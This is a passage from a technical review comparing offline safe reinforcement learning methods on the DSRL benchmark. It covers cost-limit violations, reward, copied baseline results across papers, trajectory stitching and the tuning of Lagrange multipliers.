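Errors in cost estimates matter mainly because they can lead to violations, which several papers have measured on the DSRL tasks. The newest generative methods stay within the cost limit on almost every task in the papers that introduced them, while multiplier methods from 2021 and 2022 often exceed it. But BC-Safe, a simple imitation baseline, does about as well as the best of these methods. Papers also differ surprisingly often on whether a method is safe on a given task.

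### The original benchmark results

Liu and colleagues' 2023 benchmark averages each method's normalised cost over three limits (20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 for the other suites). The last column of the table gives the number of tasks on which that average was at most 1.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium, mean cost | BulletSafetyGym, mean cost | MetaDrive, mean cost | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
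|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 31 |
| CDT | 1.06 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 21 |
| CPQ | 2.79 | 1.12 | 0.06 | 20 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.70 | 3.80 | 0.39 | 14 |
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 | 3.11 | 2.05 | 8 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 | 2.55 | 2.77 | 8 |

BC-Safe was by far the safest method. Liu and colleagues write that it stayed below the limit on every task, but in their results it exceeded the limit on seven, with its highest normalised cost, 3.38, on CarCircle2.

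CDT kept the limit on only one more task than CPQ, but its violations were much smaller. CDT's worst average was 2.53, while CPQ's was 12.51. Nine of CPQ's 20 safe tasks were in MetaDrive, where it kept the limit by acting extremely cautiously.

The main text of the benchmark paper shows only 15 of the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks. On those, the average normalised cost is 1.01 for CDT, 2.88 for BCQ-Lag, 3.15 for CPQ and 0.60 for BC-Safe. The omitted tasks include all four Circle tasks, which are among the hardest. BulletSafetyGym has Circle tasks with almost the same definition, and most methods are safer there. CDT's normalised cost was 0.95 on Bullet's CarCircle but 1.73 and 2.53 on SafetyGymnasium's CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, even though the SafetyGymnasium limits are twice as high. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to SafetyGymnasium's longer episodes and shorter simulation steps.

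### Two comparisons at a limit of 10

Two papers from 2026 cover all 38 tasks at a single limit of 10, with three training runs and 20 episodes per run. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced SDGD in May, and Hu and colleagues' paper on QPT followed in September. The table counts the tasks each method kept within the limit. For methods in both papers, the last column counts the tasks that the method passes in one paper and fails in the other.

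| Method | SDGD paper, tasks within the limit | QPT paper, tasks within the limit | Tasks on which the papers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | – | 38 | – |
| BC-Safe | – | 37 | – |
| SDGD | 36 | – | – |
| FISOR | 27 | 33 | 6 |
| CAPS | 21 | 25 | 8 |
| CPQ | 17 | 27 | 10 |
| CDT | 16 | 23 | 11 |
| OASIS | – | 21 | – |
| CCAC | 20 | – | – |
| BCQ-Lag | – | 15 | – |
| TREBI | 14 | – | – |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 14 | 12 |

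(The summary row in the SDGD paper lists 14 safe tasks for CPQ and 15 for TREBI, but its task-by-task results give 17 and 14.)

SDGD exceeded the limit only on PointCircle1, with a normalised cost of 2.74, and on DroneCircle, with 4.56. Its average cost across all tasks was 0.70, and no other method in its paper averaged below 1. CAPS had the next lowest average, at 1.66. CCAC stayed within the limit on nearly as many tasks as CAPS but averaged 5.38, because its cost was more than 30 times the limit on both CarButton tasks.

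The SDGD paper does not test BC-Safe, which only imitates the safe runs, and this is a serious omission. BC-Safe kept the limit on 37 tasks in Hu and colleagues' comparison, and SDGD kept it on 36 in the SDGD paper's comparison. A count of 36 is therefore weak evidence for an elaborate method unless that method also earns more reward than BC-Safe.

The multiplier methods in these comparisons are also old. BCQ-Lag dates from 2021 and COptiDICE from 2022, and neither comparison paper includes O3SRL, which was safe on all eight Bullet tasks at a limit of 5 in Chemingui and colleagues' tests. The results therefore give little evidence of how the best current multiplier method compares with the best current generative one. They also don't show that generative methods are safer in general, because CPQ, a penalty method from 2021, kept the limit on more tasks than CDT in both papers, although nine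 of those were again driving tasks on which it earned almost no reward.

The two papers also don't show which new method is safest. Neither includes the other's method or B2R, which kept the limit on 35 tasks in the three-limit comparison by Su and colleagues.

### How much depends on the limit

Suppose a policy in SafetyGymnasium has a cost of 30 at every limit. At limits of 20, 40 and 80, its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so the original benchmark would list it as safe. At a limit of 10, its normalised cost is 3.

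A method that adapts to the limit can do better than this fixed policy, but CDT did not adapt enough. Its SafetyGymnasium average rose from 1.06 in the original benchmark to 2.73 at Hu and colleagues' limit of 10, and BCQ-Lag's rose from 3.29 to 6.70. BC-Safe's stayed almost the same, at 0.75 and 0.74, probably because it selects new training data for each limit.

*GAS*, published in February 2026, includes a more direct test of strictness. It introduces Goal-Assisted Stitching, a method that learns which combinations of reward and cost are achievable from each state and trains a simple network to pursue them. The paper sets each task's limits as shares of the maximum cost. The tight limits are 10%, 20% and 30% of it, and the loose ones are 70%, 80% and 90%. Each score averages three limits, five training runs and ten episodes. These are the results on the eight Bullet tasks:

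| Method | Tight limits, mean cost | Tight limits, tasks kept | Loose limits, mean cost | Loose limits, tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.67 | 8 | 0.87 | 8 |
| FISOR | under 0.1 | 8 | under 0.1 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.69 | 6 | 0.75 | 7 |
| CDT | 1.12 | 3 | 0.76 | 8 |
| WSAC | 1.24 | 7 | 0.90 | 5 |
| CCAC | 1.31 | 5 | 0.65 | 7 |
| CPQ | 1.42 | 4 | 0.60 | 7 |
| COptiDICE | 2.26 | 2 | 0.50 | 8 |
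| VOCE | 3.10 | 2 | 1.06 | 4 |

At loose limits, the older methods look as safe as the newer ones. CPQ's average is lower than CDT's, and COptiDICE keeps the limit on every task. But COptiDICE probably did not become more careful. If a policy always incurs the same cost, its normalised cost is that cost, as a share of the maximum, multiplied by

$$\tfrac13\Big(\tfrac{1}{0.1}+\tfrac{1}{0.2}+\tfrac{1}{0.3}\Big)\approx 6.1 \;\text{ at tight limits, and }\; \tfrac13\Big(\tfrac{1}{0.7}+\tfrac{1}{0.8}+\tfrac{1}{0.9}\Big)\approx 1.26 \;\text{ at loose ones.}$$

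COptiDICE's averages of 2.26 and 0.50 then correspond to 37% and 40% of the maximum. Its number of safe tasks rose from two to eight, although its behavior was almost the same.

On some tasks, certain methods incurred about the same cost whatever the limit. On BallRun, two critic-based methods, WSAC and VOCE, had normalised costs of 7.10 at tight limits and about 1.45 at loose ones. Both figures work out to a cost of about 92 per 100-step episode, while the highest cost recorded for the task in DSRL is 80. BallRun also accounts for most of WSAC's poor average at tight limits, which falls from 1.24 to 0.40 without it. *GAS* nevertheless describes WSAC as one of several methods with severe violations on each task. That description fits SafetyGymnasium's four Circle tasks, where WSAC's normalised cost at tight limits ranged from 1.29 to 5.12.

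CDT responded to the limit but did not lower its cost enough when the limit was strict. In a further test at nine limits from 10% to 90% of the maximum, its violations mostly occurred at limits below 30%.

In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024), which introduced FISOR, Zheng, Li and colleagues tried three limits on methods that constrain average cost and found that a lower limit led to a higher final cost on some tasks. FISOR doesn't take a limit because it tries to avoid every violation.

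The newer methods are therefore safer mostly at tight limits. This advantage still matters because loose limits permit very unsafe behaviour. On BallRun, the loose limits allow violations in 56 to 72 of the 100 steps.

### The same method with different results

The SDGD and QPT papers have five methods in common, which gives 190 combinations of method and task. In 47 of these (about a quarter), the method is safe in one paper and unsafe in the other, even though both papers use the same benchmark, stated limit, and numbers of training runs and episodes.

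The ranking of the methods differs less between the two papers than the counts do. In both, FISOR comes first and COptiDICE last, with CDT just above it. Hu and colleagues' counts are higher for every shared method, sometimes by a lot.

The original CDT paper reported safe results on five Bullet tasks at a limit of 10. CDT was also safe on all five in Hu and colleagues' comparison, with normalised costs from 0.78 to 0.99. But in the SDGD paper it exceeded the limit on three of them, with costs of 1.60 on AntRun, 1.44 on CarRun and 1.57 on DroneCircle. Its reward on CarRun was also only 0.34 there, against 0.99 in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The version of CDT in the SDGD paper was probably poorly trained, at least on that task.

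Hu and colleagues' results for COptiDICE differ from those in the other papers. The table shows the cost that four papers report for COptiDICE on easysparse, a MetaDrive task with easy roads and light traffic. The last column converts normalised cost into cost per episode. For the average over three limits, the conversion assumes that the cost was the same at each limit.

| Comparison | Limit | Normalised cost | Approximate cost per episode |
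|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | average over 10, 20 and 40 | 5.44 | 93 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 5 | 18.21 | 91 |
| SDGD paper | 10 | 9.94 | 99 |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 | 0.86 | 9 |

Three papers report a cost between 90 and 100 for COptiDICE, while Hu and colleagues report about a tenth of that. Their version also earned a reward of only 0.07, against about 0.9 in the other three, so it was safe mainly because it accomplished very little. One likely reason for the difference is that they chose each method's settings by its test results. They reported the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit, or the one with the lowest cost if none did. Under this rule, a method that usually exceeds the limit appears safe if any setting keeps it within the limit, even with very little reward.

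### Copied results

Several papers report the same numbers, so some of the agreement between them is not independent evidence. Hu and colleagues say that they ran the baselines themselves, but on the four Button tasks, their rewards and costs for BCQ-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE match the original benchmark exactly. The benchmark averages its figures over limits of 20, 40 and 80, whereas Hu and colleagues give their limit as 10.

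The difference is large. The table compares normalised costs on CarButton1 with those Zheng and colleagues reported at an actual limit of 10.

| Method | Original benchmark, three limits | Hu and colleagues, stated limit of 10 | Zheng and colleagues, limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 1.63 | 1.63 | 6.68 |
| CPQ | 9.66 | 9.66 | 40.06 |
| COptiDICE | 1.68 | 1.68 | 4.63 |

This mistake makes the older methods look safer than they are, so it does not favour QPT. It does not change the counts of safe tasks, because all three methods exceed the limit on all four Button tasks with or without it. But it lowers their SafetyGymnasium averages and makes the other baseline results harder to trust.

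The same problem affects BC-Safe. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, it exceeds the limit only on CarCircle2, with a reward of 0.54 and a normalised cost of 3.38. Both numbers match the original averages over three limits, so BC-Safe's true result on that task at a limit of 10 is unclear, and it may have kept the limit on all 38 tasks.

Other matching results are less harmful because the limits were the same. On seven SafetyGymnasium tasks, Hu and colleagues report the same results for BCQ-Lag, CPQ, COptiDICE and FISOR as Zheng and colleagues. The SDGD paper's results for COptiDICE, CPQ, CDT and TREBI on the six Button, Goal and Push tasks that use a car also match those of Zheng and colleagues. Reusing published results saves computing and prevents researchers from weakening a competing method by training it carelessly. However, a flaw in one paper's experiments can then reappear in several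 others and look like confirmation.

Copying results from another paper can introduce errors. Su and colleagues, who say that some of their results come from the DSRL implementation, report a normalised cost of 2.47 for BCQ-Lag on DroneRun. In the original benchmark, 2.47 is the cost for BEAR-Lag, and the cost for BCQ-Lag is 5.54.

### Results in a method's own paper

FISOR, SDGD, GAS, B2R and QPT each rank as the safest method, or close to it, in the paper that introduced them. Authors know their own method best and can keep improving it until the results are good, but they may put less effort into competing methods. They also choose which tasks to report, and FISOR shows how much that choice can matter.

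Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 of the 38 DSRL tasks, using the same settings for every task and limits of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. FISOR stayed within the limit on all 26. The 12 tasks they left out were all those with a point robot, the two CarCircle tasks and two of the velocity tasks. In the SDGD paper, FISOR stayed within the limit on 24 of the 26 tasks but on only three of the other 12. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, it did so on all 26 and on seven of the other 12.

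The worst of these failures were on SafetyGymnasium's Circle tasks. FISOR's normalised costs there ranged from 8.32 to 15.95 in the SDGD paper and from 1.46 to 12.80 in Hu and colleagues' comparison. *GAS* reports that FISOR violated tight limits on three of the same four tasks. This is better evidence than most, because three papers found a similar weakness in FISOR, which none of them proposed.

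FISOR has also kept the limit fairly consistently across papers. It stayed within a limit of 10 on all 17 Bullet and MetaDrive tasks in both papers that tested it there. But Chemingui and colleagues found that it exceeded a limit of 5 on two of the eight Bullet tasks.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark comes closer to a neutral comparison, since its purpose was to test existing methods. But all seven people who wrote the CDT paper also worked on the benchmark, so it is not an independent test of CDT. Their finding that BC-Safe was safer than CDT is more convincing because it goes against their own method.

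### Small samples and narrow margins

A normalised cost of 0.98 counts as safe and 1.02 as unsafe, but the experiments are often too small to distinguish them. Three training runs with 20 episodes each give 60 episodes. If cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation equal to the limit, the standard error of the mean is $1/\sqrt{60} \approx 0.13$. The uncertainty is larger if the training runs also differ.

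Many of the reported successes fall within that range. Normalised cost was between 0.90 and 0.98 on seven of SDGD's 36 safe tasks, and between 0.90 and 0.99 on 13 of QPT's 38. Hu and colleagues' rule for choosing settings makes such results more likely, because the configuration with the highest reward among those below the limit will often be just below it. Some of these policies would probably exceed the limit in a second set of test episodes. Hu and colleagues report QPT's variation between training runs for two tasks, and the standard deviations were only 0.03 and 0.04. QPT may therefore vary less than in the rough calculation, but even variation that small makes 0.99 hard to distinguish from 1.

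*GAS* gives standard deviations for every result. On DroneCircle at tight limits, GAS had a mean normalised cost of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.27. If the standard deviation measures variation between training runs and the costs follow a bell curve, a policy from a single run would have about a 44% chance of exceeding the limit.

None of these comparisons reports how many individual episodes exceeded the limit. A method can exceed it often even when its average is acceptable. Haroon and Fleming found that BC-Safe did so in about one episode in four.

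### Where the data came from

Like the data in CDT's original experiment, the DSRL data may favour methods that imitate runs with a chosen cost. Liu and colleagues collected the data by training seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms in the simulator. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training and kept the policies random enough to adapt when it changed. Then they merged the runs from different algorithms, settings and limits, and discarded many that had nearly the same total reward and cost as others.

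As a result, the datasets contain runs at many levels of cost, often from agents trained to maximise reward at about that level. Keeping only the runs with a cost below 10 therefore tends to select competent, careful behaviour, which helps BC-Safe, B2R and CDT.

Ordinary driving logs would be different because human drivers do not aim for a cost of 10 on one trip and 40 on the next. A low total may only mean that the road was empty or the driver was slow, so imitating low-cost trips could produce a policy that is too cautious or unsafe in traffic.

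The DSRL data are not perfectly balanced either. *GAS* points out that most steps have both a low reward-to-go and a low cost-to-go, partly because both totals shrink towards zero as an episode ends. The method compensates by drawing more training examples from the steps with the highest rewards at each level of cost.

Four of the seven algorithms that generated the data use PID multipliers. Liu and colleagues report that, with suitable settings, their versions of the algorithms were safer than earlier versions on most tasks. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use the same kind of multiplier but have to update it from recorded data instead of new episodes, so their poor results do not show that multipliers fail in general.

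### Evidence from outside the benchmark

Liu and colleagues ask other researchers to contribute more varied datasets, ideally from the real world, and the SDGD paper leaves real-world validation to future work. The advertising test by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, is valuable because it compared both families on a live system. In that test, TREBI missed its target less often than BCQ-Lag or BCORLE($\lambda$).

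TREBI also ranked above BCQ-Lag in Zheng and colleagues' simulated comparison, where it kept the limit on five of 26 tasks and BCQ-Lag kept it on none. But advertising differs greatly from driving or robot control, and a violation in the advertising test cost an advertiser money without injuring anyone.

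## How much reward remains once the limit is kept

A policy that leaves a car parked stays within any cost limit, so the number of tasks a method completes safely is of little use without the rewards it earns on them. Among policies that keep the limit, the newer generative methods usually earn more reward than the older penalty methods, but it is less clear how much more they earn than BC-Safe. To beat BC-Safe, a method must either pick out the best of the recorded safe runs or combine parts of different runs into one that is better than any of them.

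### Safe tasks with almost no reward

In the comparison at a limit of 10 from *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, CPQ and CCAC were each safe on nine MetaDrive tasks, but both earned slightly less reward there than the worst recorded run (normalised rewards from −0.08 to −0.04). Of the 29 tasks outside MetaDrive, CPQ was safe on only eight and CCAC on eleven.

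The table's last column counts the safe tasks on which a method's reward was above 0.25. This cut-off is arbitrary, but it excludes most policies that accomplish very little.

| Method | Safe tasks | Safe MetaDrive tasks | Safe tasks with reward above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDGD | 36 | 9 | 20 |
| FISOR | 27 | 9 | 16 |
| CAPS | 21 | 5 | 10 |
| CCAC | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| CPQ | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| CDT | 16 | 7 | 10 |
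| TREBI | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 0 | 2 |

CDT now ranks level with CAPS and well above CPQ and CCAC. SDGD still ranks first. Its task-by-task results show the highest reward among safe methods on 20 tasks, including ties (the paper reports 21), but on six of those 20 its reward was 0.21 or less.

Average reward over all 38 tasks gives a very different ranking. COptiDICE comes first with 0.46, compared with 0.33 for SDGD, but it exceeded the cost limit on 36 of the tasks. Its average therefore mostly measures how much reward a policy can earn by ignoring cost.

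The SDGD paper leaves out BC-Safe, but the three-limit results of Su and colleagues allow a rough comparison. In those results, BC-Safe's average reward is 0.34 on SafetyGymnasium, 0.52 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.18 on MetaDrive. SDGD's averages on the same suites work out to 0.27, 0.39 and 0.42. SDGD faced stricter limits, which tend to reduce reward, so its lower averages on the first two suites don't show that it is worse than BC-Safe, but its advantage seems to be mostly in the driving tasks.

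CDT's original experiment is a more direct comparison because both methods were safe. CDT earned more reward, which doesn't require joining runs, because BC-Safe imitates every safe run, good or mediocre, while a user can ask CDT for the best ones.

### Joining the good halves of two runs

Suppose the data contain two runs that cross at one state, halfway through. Each has one good half and one bad half.

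| | First half, reward / cost | Second half, reward / cost | Total, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 5 / 0 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Run B | 1 / 6 | 5 / 0 | 6 / 6 |
| First half of A, second half of B | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

Under a cost limit of 5, BC-Safe discards both runs and has nothing left to imitate. Under a limit of 10, it keeps both and follows each about half the time at the crossing. Its average reward and average cost are then both 6, no better than the data.

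A value-based method can find the joined run because it learns from single steps. At the crossing, its critics estimate the value of both recorded continuations. One gives a reward of 5 at no cost, and the other gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 6, so the policy chooses the first whatever the multiplier. Further training propagates the first continuation's values back to the start of run A, where the estimated reward becomes $5 + 5 = 10$ and the estimated cost becomes $0 + 0 = 0$, although no recorded run achieved those totals.

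A transformer that imitates runs according to their totals has no such step. In its training data, the start of run A appears only with a total reward of 6 and a total cost of 6. If a user requests those totals, the remaining reward and cost at the crossing are 1 and 6, which lead the model into A's bad half. If the user requests a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, the remaining totals at the crossing would be 5 and 0, which match B's good half. But the model was never trained on a request for 10 and 0, so its actions before the crossing are unreliable. A model with memory has a further problem, because no recorded run combines A's first half with remaining totals of 5 and 0.

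*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that when safe runs with high reward are scarce in a real dataset, asking a model for high reward and low cost does not reliably produce both.

### When imitation by return is enough

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a model that imitates runs by their total reward comes close to the best policy. As in the earlier bound for CDT-style transformers, the recorded drivers must achieve the requested return with probability at least $\alpha_f$ from every starting state (return coverage), and each step may depart from its usual outcome with probability at most $\epsilon$. The requested return must also decrease at each step by exactly the reward received.

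With the right request, the shortfall from the best possible policy over $H$ steps is then at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f}+3\right)H^2 .$$

In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model finds the best policy exactly, but return coverage requires that some recorded runs already earn as much as that policy. In the crossing example, no run has a reward of 10, so $\alpha_f$ is zero for that request and the guarantee does not apply. The theorem gives conditions for recovering the best behaviour in the data and does not cover joining runs.

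Small departures from determinism also loosen the bound a lot. With 200 steps, at most one unit of reward per step and 10% coverage, the bound is below the largest possible total reward only if fewer than about one step in 2,600 has an unusual outcome.

Return coverage can also require a very large dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic problem with four states in which a return-conditioned method needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ runs of $H$ steps to learn a policy better than the recorded behaviour. For episodes of 20 steps, that is ten billion runs. A value-based method needs only enough examples of each useful transition, because it can combine transitions from different runs.

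Their experiments, which had no cost limit, mostly agree with the theory. Value-based learners did better on most of the robot datasets, especially in mazes where the policy had to join parts of different runs. The Decision Transformer did better on a pen-handling task with 25 human demonstrations, but the value-based learners performed well again on a version with 5,000 expert runs. Imitation conditioned on return is therefore a sensible choice when the dataset is small but of good quality.

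### Correcting the reward target

One remedy is to change the rewards-to-go that the transformer trains on. *Q-learning Decision Transformer* (2022) first trains a value-based learner, then replaces the recorded rewards-to-go with learned values. In the crossing example, the reward-to-go at the start of run A would rise from 6 to 10, so the training data would include a request for 10.

*Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) extended the idea to tasks with a cost limit. Its method, the Constrained Q-learning Decision Transformer (CQDT), relabels trajectories with learned value functions while balancing reward against safety. Wang and Zhou report that it beat several baselines. The relabelling is difficult because the best achievable reward depends on the limit. *GAS* calls CQDT extremely inefficient because it trains many reinforcement learning policies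 under each constraint. CQDT also depends on the accuracy of its value functions.

A policy can combine parts of different runs to some extent without a critic. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose requesting the highest reward-to-go recorded at each state, instead of following the usual rule of subtracting each reward from the previous request. At the crossing, the highest is 5, from run B, so a policy that arrives along A's first half switches to B's second half. They prove that this method is never worse than the usual rule.

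The rule still compares only whole recorded continuations. Suppose a third run starts where A does, never crosses another run, and earns 7. Because 7 is more than A's recorded 6, the rule follows the third run from the start and misses the joined run worth 10. Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that looking ahead over more steps closes this gap, and that with enough steps the method finds the best policy the data support. With that much lookahead, the method does much of what a value function does.

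Their own results suggest that a critic helps. On nine robot datasets without costs, a plain Decision Transformer scored 673 in total. Better targets raised this to 688, adding a learned reward critic in training raised it to about 764, and an existing transformer method with a critic reached 808. This supports the design of QPT, in which Hu and colleagues combine a transformer with reward and cost critics.

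### How GAS joins segments

GAS is designed to get the benefit of joining runs under a cost limit without training a critic on its own estimates. It also drops the transformer, because in a test on CarCircle at three cost limits, CDT performed almost the same with a memory of ten steps as with a memory of one. *GAS* concludes that the attention mechanism makes little use of earlier steps, and that a history of mediocre actions can lead the model to repeat them. The test covers one simulated task, where the current state probably contains nearly everything the policy needs. Memory could matter more in traffic, where a driving policy may have to account for a cyclist who is now hidden behind a lorry.

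GAS trains an ordinary feed-forward network in four steps:

1. **Cut the runs into segments.** For every recorded step, GAS calculates the reward and cost up to each possible later step, as well as up to the end of the run. A segment from step 60 to step 110 becomes an example of what is achievable with 50 steps left. A car in a similar state with 50 steps left can learn from it, although the original driver was in the middle of the episode.
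2. **Relabel each transition.** If a segment earned reward $R$ at cost $C$, GAS draws a reward target $\hat R$ within 10% of $R$ and a cost target $\hat C$ anywhere between $C$ and the maximum cost. A segment with a cost of 2 can therefore serve as an example for a limit of 10 or 30, and no segment ever exceeds its own cost target.
3. **Learn two goal functions.** Given a state, the targets and the time left, $V_R$ estimates the highest reward achievable within the cost target, and $V_C$ estimates the cost that goes with it.
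4. **Train the policy.** The policy takes the state, the time left, the targets and both goals as inputs. It imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose segments did better than the reward goal.

The reward goal function minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\alpha-\mathbb{1}[A<0]\big|\;A^2\Big],\qquad A=\mathbb{1}\big[V_C<\hat C\big]\,R-V_R ,$$

which is expectile regression, the lopsided average that FISOR also uses. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the setting in the main experiments, segments that beat the current goal get four times the weight of those that fall short. The cost goal function uses the same weights but fits the segments' costs. Neither function trains on its own estimate for the next state, so errors cannot build up along a run as they do in a critic.

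At the crossing, the recorded rewards-to-go are 5 and 1. If both are equally common and satisfy the cost target, the reward goal is 4.2. This is high enough to favour the drives with a reward-to-go of 5, although no driver earned 4.2. Liu, Yang and colleagues prove that such in-between values can keep a method from finding the best policy. They recommend quantile regression, which would return 5 here.

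A rare good half is a bigger problem. If only one continuation in ten earns 5, the reward goal at $\alpha = 0.8$ falls to about 2.2. In a maze test by Liu, Yang and colleagues, where 10% of the runs showed the way to the goal, their method could join runs at $\alpha = 0.95$ but not at 0.85. When only 1% did, it needed 0.99. GAS cannot raise $\alpha$ that far without trouble, because a high setting also gives more weight to lucky runs. At 0.99, it exceeded the limit on DroneRun. Settings from 0.6 to 0.9 worked well, and at 0.5, where the average is no longer lopsided, GAS performed much like CDT.

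GAS also combines parts of different runs less than a critic would. At the start of run A, the only full-length label is still a reward of 6 and a cost of 6, so the goal functions have no evidence that a reward of 10 with a cost of 0 is possible. The paper acknowledges a related limit, which is that GAS selects better segments from the safe data but does not build new safe runs by combining safe and unsafe data, as reinforcement learning can.

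### Rewards at tight and loose limits

The table shows average rewards on the eight Bullet tasks at the GAS paper's tight and loose limits. The paper divides each reward by the highest in the dataset, so its scores are on a slightly different scale from DSRL's.

| Method | Reward at tight limits | Reward at loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| CDT | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| CAPS | 0.58 | 0.77 |
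| CPQ | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| FISOR | 0.36 | 0.36 |

At tight limits, GAS earned almost the same reward as CDT without CDT's violations. Staying within the limit reduced reward more on CarCircle1, a harder task from SafetyGymnasium. GAS earned 0.56 there, compared with 0.71 for CDT and 0.69 for CAPS, which both broke the limit.

At loose limits, CDT was also safe on every Bullet task, so its rewards can be compared directly with GAS's. Most of GAS's lead comes from DroneRun (0.89 against 0.70) and AntCircle (0.77 against 0.65). CDT used 48% of the allowed cost on DroneRun and 55% on AntCircle, while GAS used 92% and 74%. *GAS* credits its stitching for the higher rewards, but some of the gain may come from using more of the allowed cost. The same pattern appears on HopperVelocity, where CDT's reward fell from 0.75 to 0.70 when the limits were loosened, while GAS's rose from 0.80 to 0.93.

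FISOR does not use the limit, so loosening it does not increase the reward. Giving up that extra reward is sensible if one violation could injure someone, but it is a large loss if the operator is willing to go up to the limit.

CPQ's average reward of 0.52 overstates its performance because it includes 1.20 on BallRun, where the cost was 45% over the limit. Without that task, the average is 0.43. CPQ has critics and could in principle stitch runs together, yet its reward was far lower than that of CDT, which could not. The ability to stitch evidently helps little when the critics are poor or too pessimistic. Not all value-based methods have this weakness, since CAPS also relies on value-based learning and came within 0.03 of CDT.

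### When a dataset needs no constraint handling

Sometimes the most rewarding behaviour in the data is already safe, so a learner that ignores cost will still stay within the limit. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues call a dataset $\epsilon$-reducible, where $\epsilon$ is the difference described earlier, the best safe reward in the data minus the best unsafe one. When this $\epsilon$ (unrelated to the one that measures chance above) is positive, the problem reduces to ordinary offline learning, but when it is negative, a learner that pursues reward will be drawn to unsafe runs. Liu and colleagues conjecture that, within a single task, a smaller $\epsilon$ makes the best safe policy harder to find.

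They used the test described earlier, which removed the unsafe runs with high reward from AntRun and DroneRun and so raised $\epsilon$ to 0.189 and 0.102 of the top reward, respectively. The table also gives results for two other learners that ignore cost, averaged over both tasks.

| Learner | Full data, reward / cost | Reduced data, reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 0.73 / 3.58 | 0.73 / 0.97 |
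| BCQ | 0.79 / 4.20 | 0.62 / 0.85 |
| BEAR | 0.67 / 1.08 | 0.59 / 0.28 |

The Decision Transformer became safe on average without losing any reward, so this method is worth trying on similar datasets before a more elaborate one. Unlike BC-Safe's filter, it keeps unsafe runs with low reward, which may still contain useful steps. But a positive $\epsilon$ did not guarantee safety on every task. The Decision Transformer's cost was still 1.03 on DroneRun, and BCQ's was 1.19 on AntRun.

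Liu and colleagues warn that $\epsilon$ is less informative when the data contain lucky runs, and that its values are not comparable between tasks. $\epsilon$ also rests on the assumption that the learner cannot earn more than the best safe run in the data. This assumption failed on CarRun, where a Decision Transformer with a cost token earned slightly more than the best recorded run, at nearly twelve times the allowed cost, even though breaking the limit had added almost no reward in the recorded runs. Any method that is good at joining parts of different runs carries the same risk, because it can combine their fast, high-cost parts into a run worse than any in the data.

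## How much tuning and computing each approach needs

Published scores are measured after someone has chosen a method's settings. An operator with recorded data and no simulator also has to choose settings, and a poor choice can turn a safe policy into one whose cost is several times the limit. All the methods have ordinary neural-network settings, such as a learning rate. The table lists the settings each approach adds.

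| Approach | What someone must set | What a bad setting does |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Only the limit for filtering the data | A very strict limit leaves too few runs to imitate |
| Multiplier methods | Step size or PID gains, starting and maximum multiplier, strength of the pull towards the data | A low or slow multiplier allows violations, and a high one destroys reward |
| Transformers | A reward target to go with each cost limit | A high target can bring in costly behaviour, and a low one wastes reward |
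| Diffusion planners | Weights for reward guidance and for the cost condition or cost gradient | Strong reward guidance pushes plans over the limit |
| Combined methods | Weights on the reward and cost terms of the loss, plus some of the settings above | The policy becomes costly, timid or erratic |

### Setting up a multiplier

With a limit of 10 and an estimated cost of 14, a step size of 0.001 raises the multiplier by only 0.004 per dual update. In the earlier example, the shortcut stops being worthwhile when the multiplier reaches 0.3, so the car would keep taking it for 75 updates if the estimate stayed at 14. With a step size of 1, the first update would raise the multiplier to 4, more than 13 times the value needed, and the car might give up most of its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the same two failures.

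One way to avoid choosing a step size is to solve for the best multiplier exactly at each update. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the exact solution is all or nothing. While the policy is fixed, the Lagrangian is a straight line in $\lambda$, so its lowest point is always at one end of the permitted range:

$$\lambda = \begin{cases}\lambda_{\max} & \text{if } \hat J_C > \kappa,\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat J_C < \kappa.\end{cases}$$

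An estimated cost of 10.1 gives the largest multiplier allowed, while 9.9 gives a multiplier of zero. Yu and colleagues avoid these jumps by using a different objective. They find its best multiplier by ternary search, which discards a third of the remaining range at each step. With a maximum multiplier of 10 and a tolerance of 0.01, the search takes 18 steps and far less computing than training a network. Someone still has to choose the maximum, and in the O3SRL test described earlier, a lower maximum made safe policies very unsafe.

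The starting value of the multiplier matters too. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) compares two starting values on BallCircle and warns that a bad one can cause extensive violations or stall training. Its agents learn from recorded data first and then practise in the environment, where they can violate constraints while still training. A purely offline agent doesn't act in the environment while the multiplier settles, so only its final policy can cause violations. A bad starting value should therefore do less damage offline, provided that training lasts long enough to correct it.

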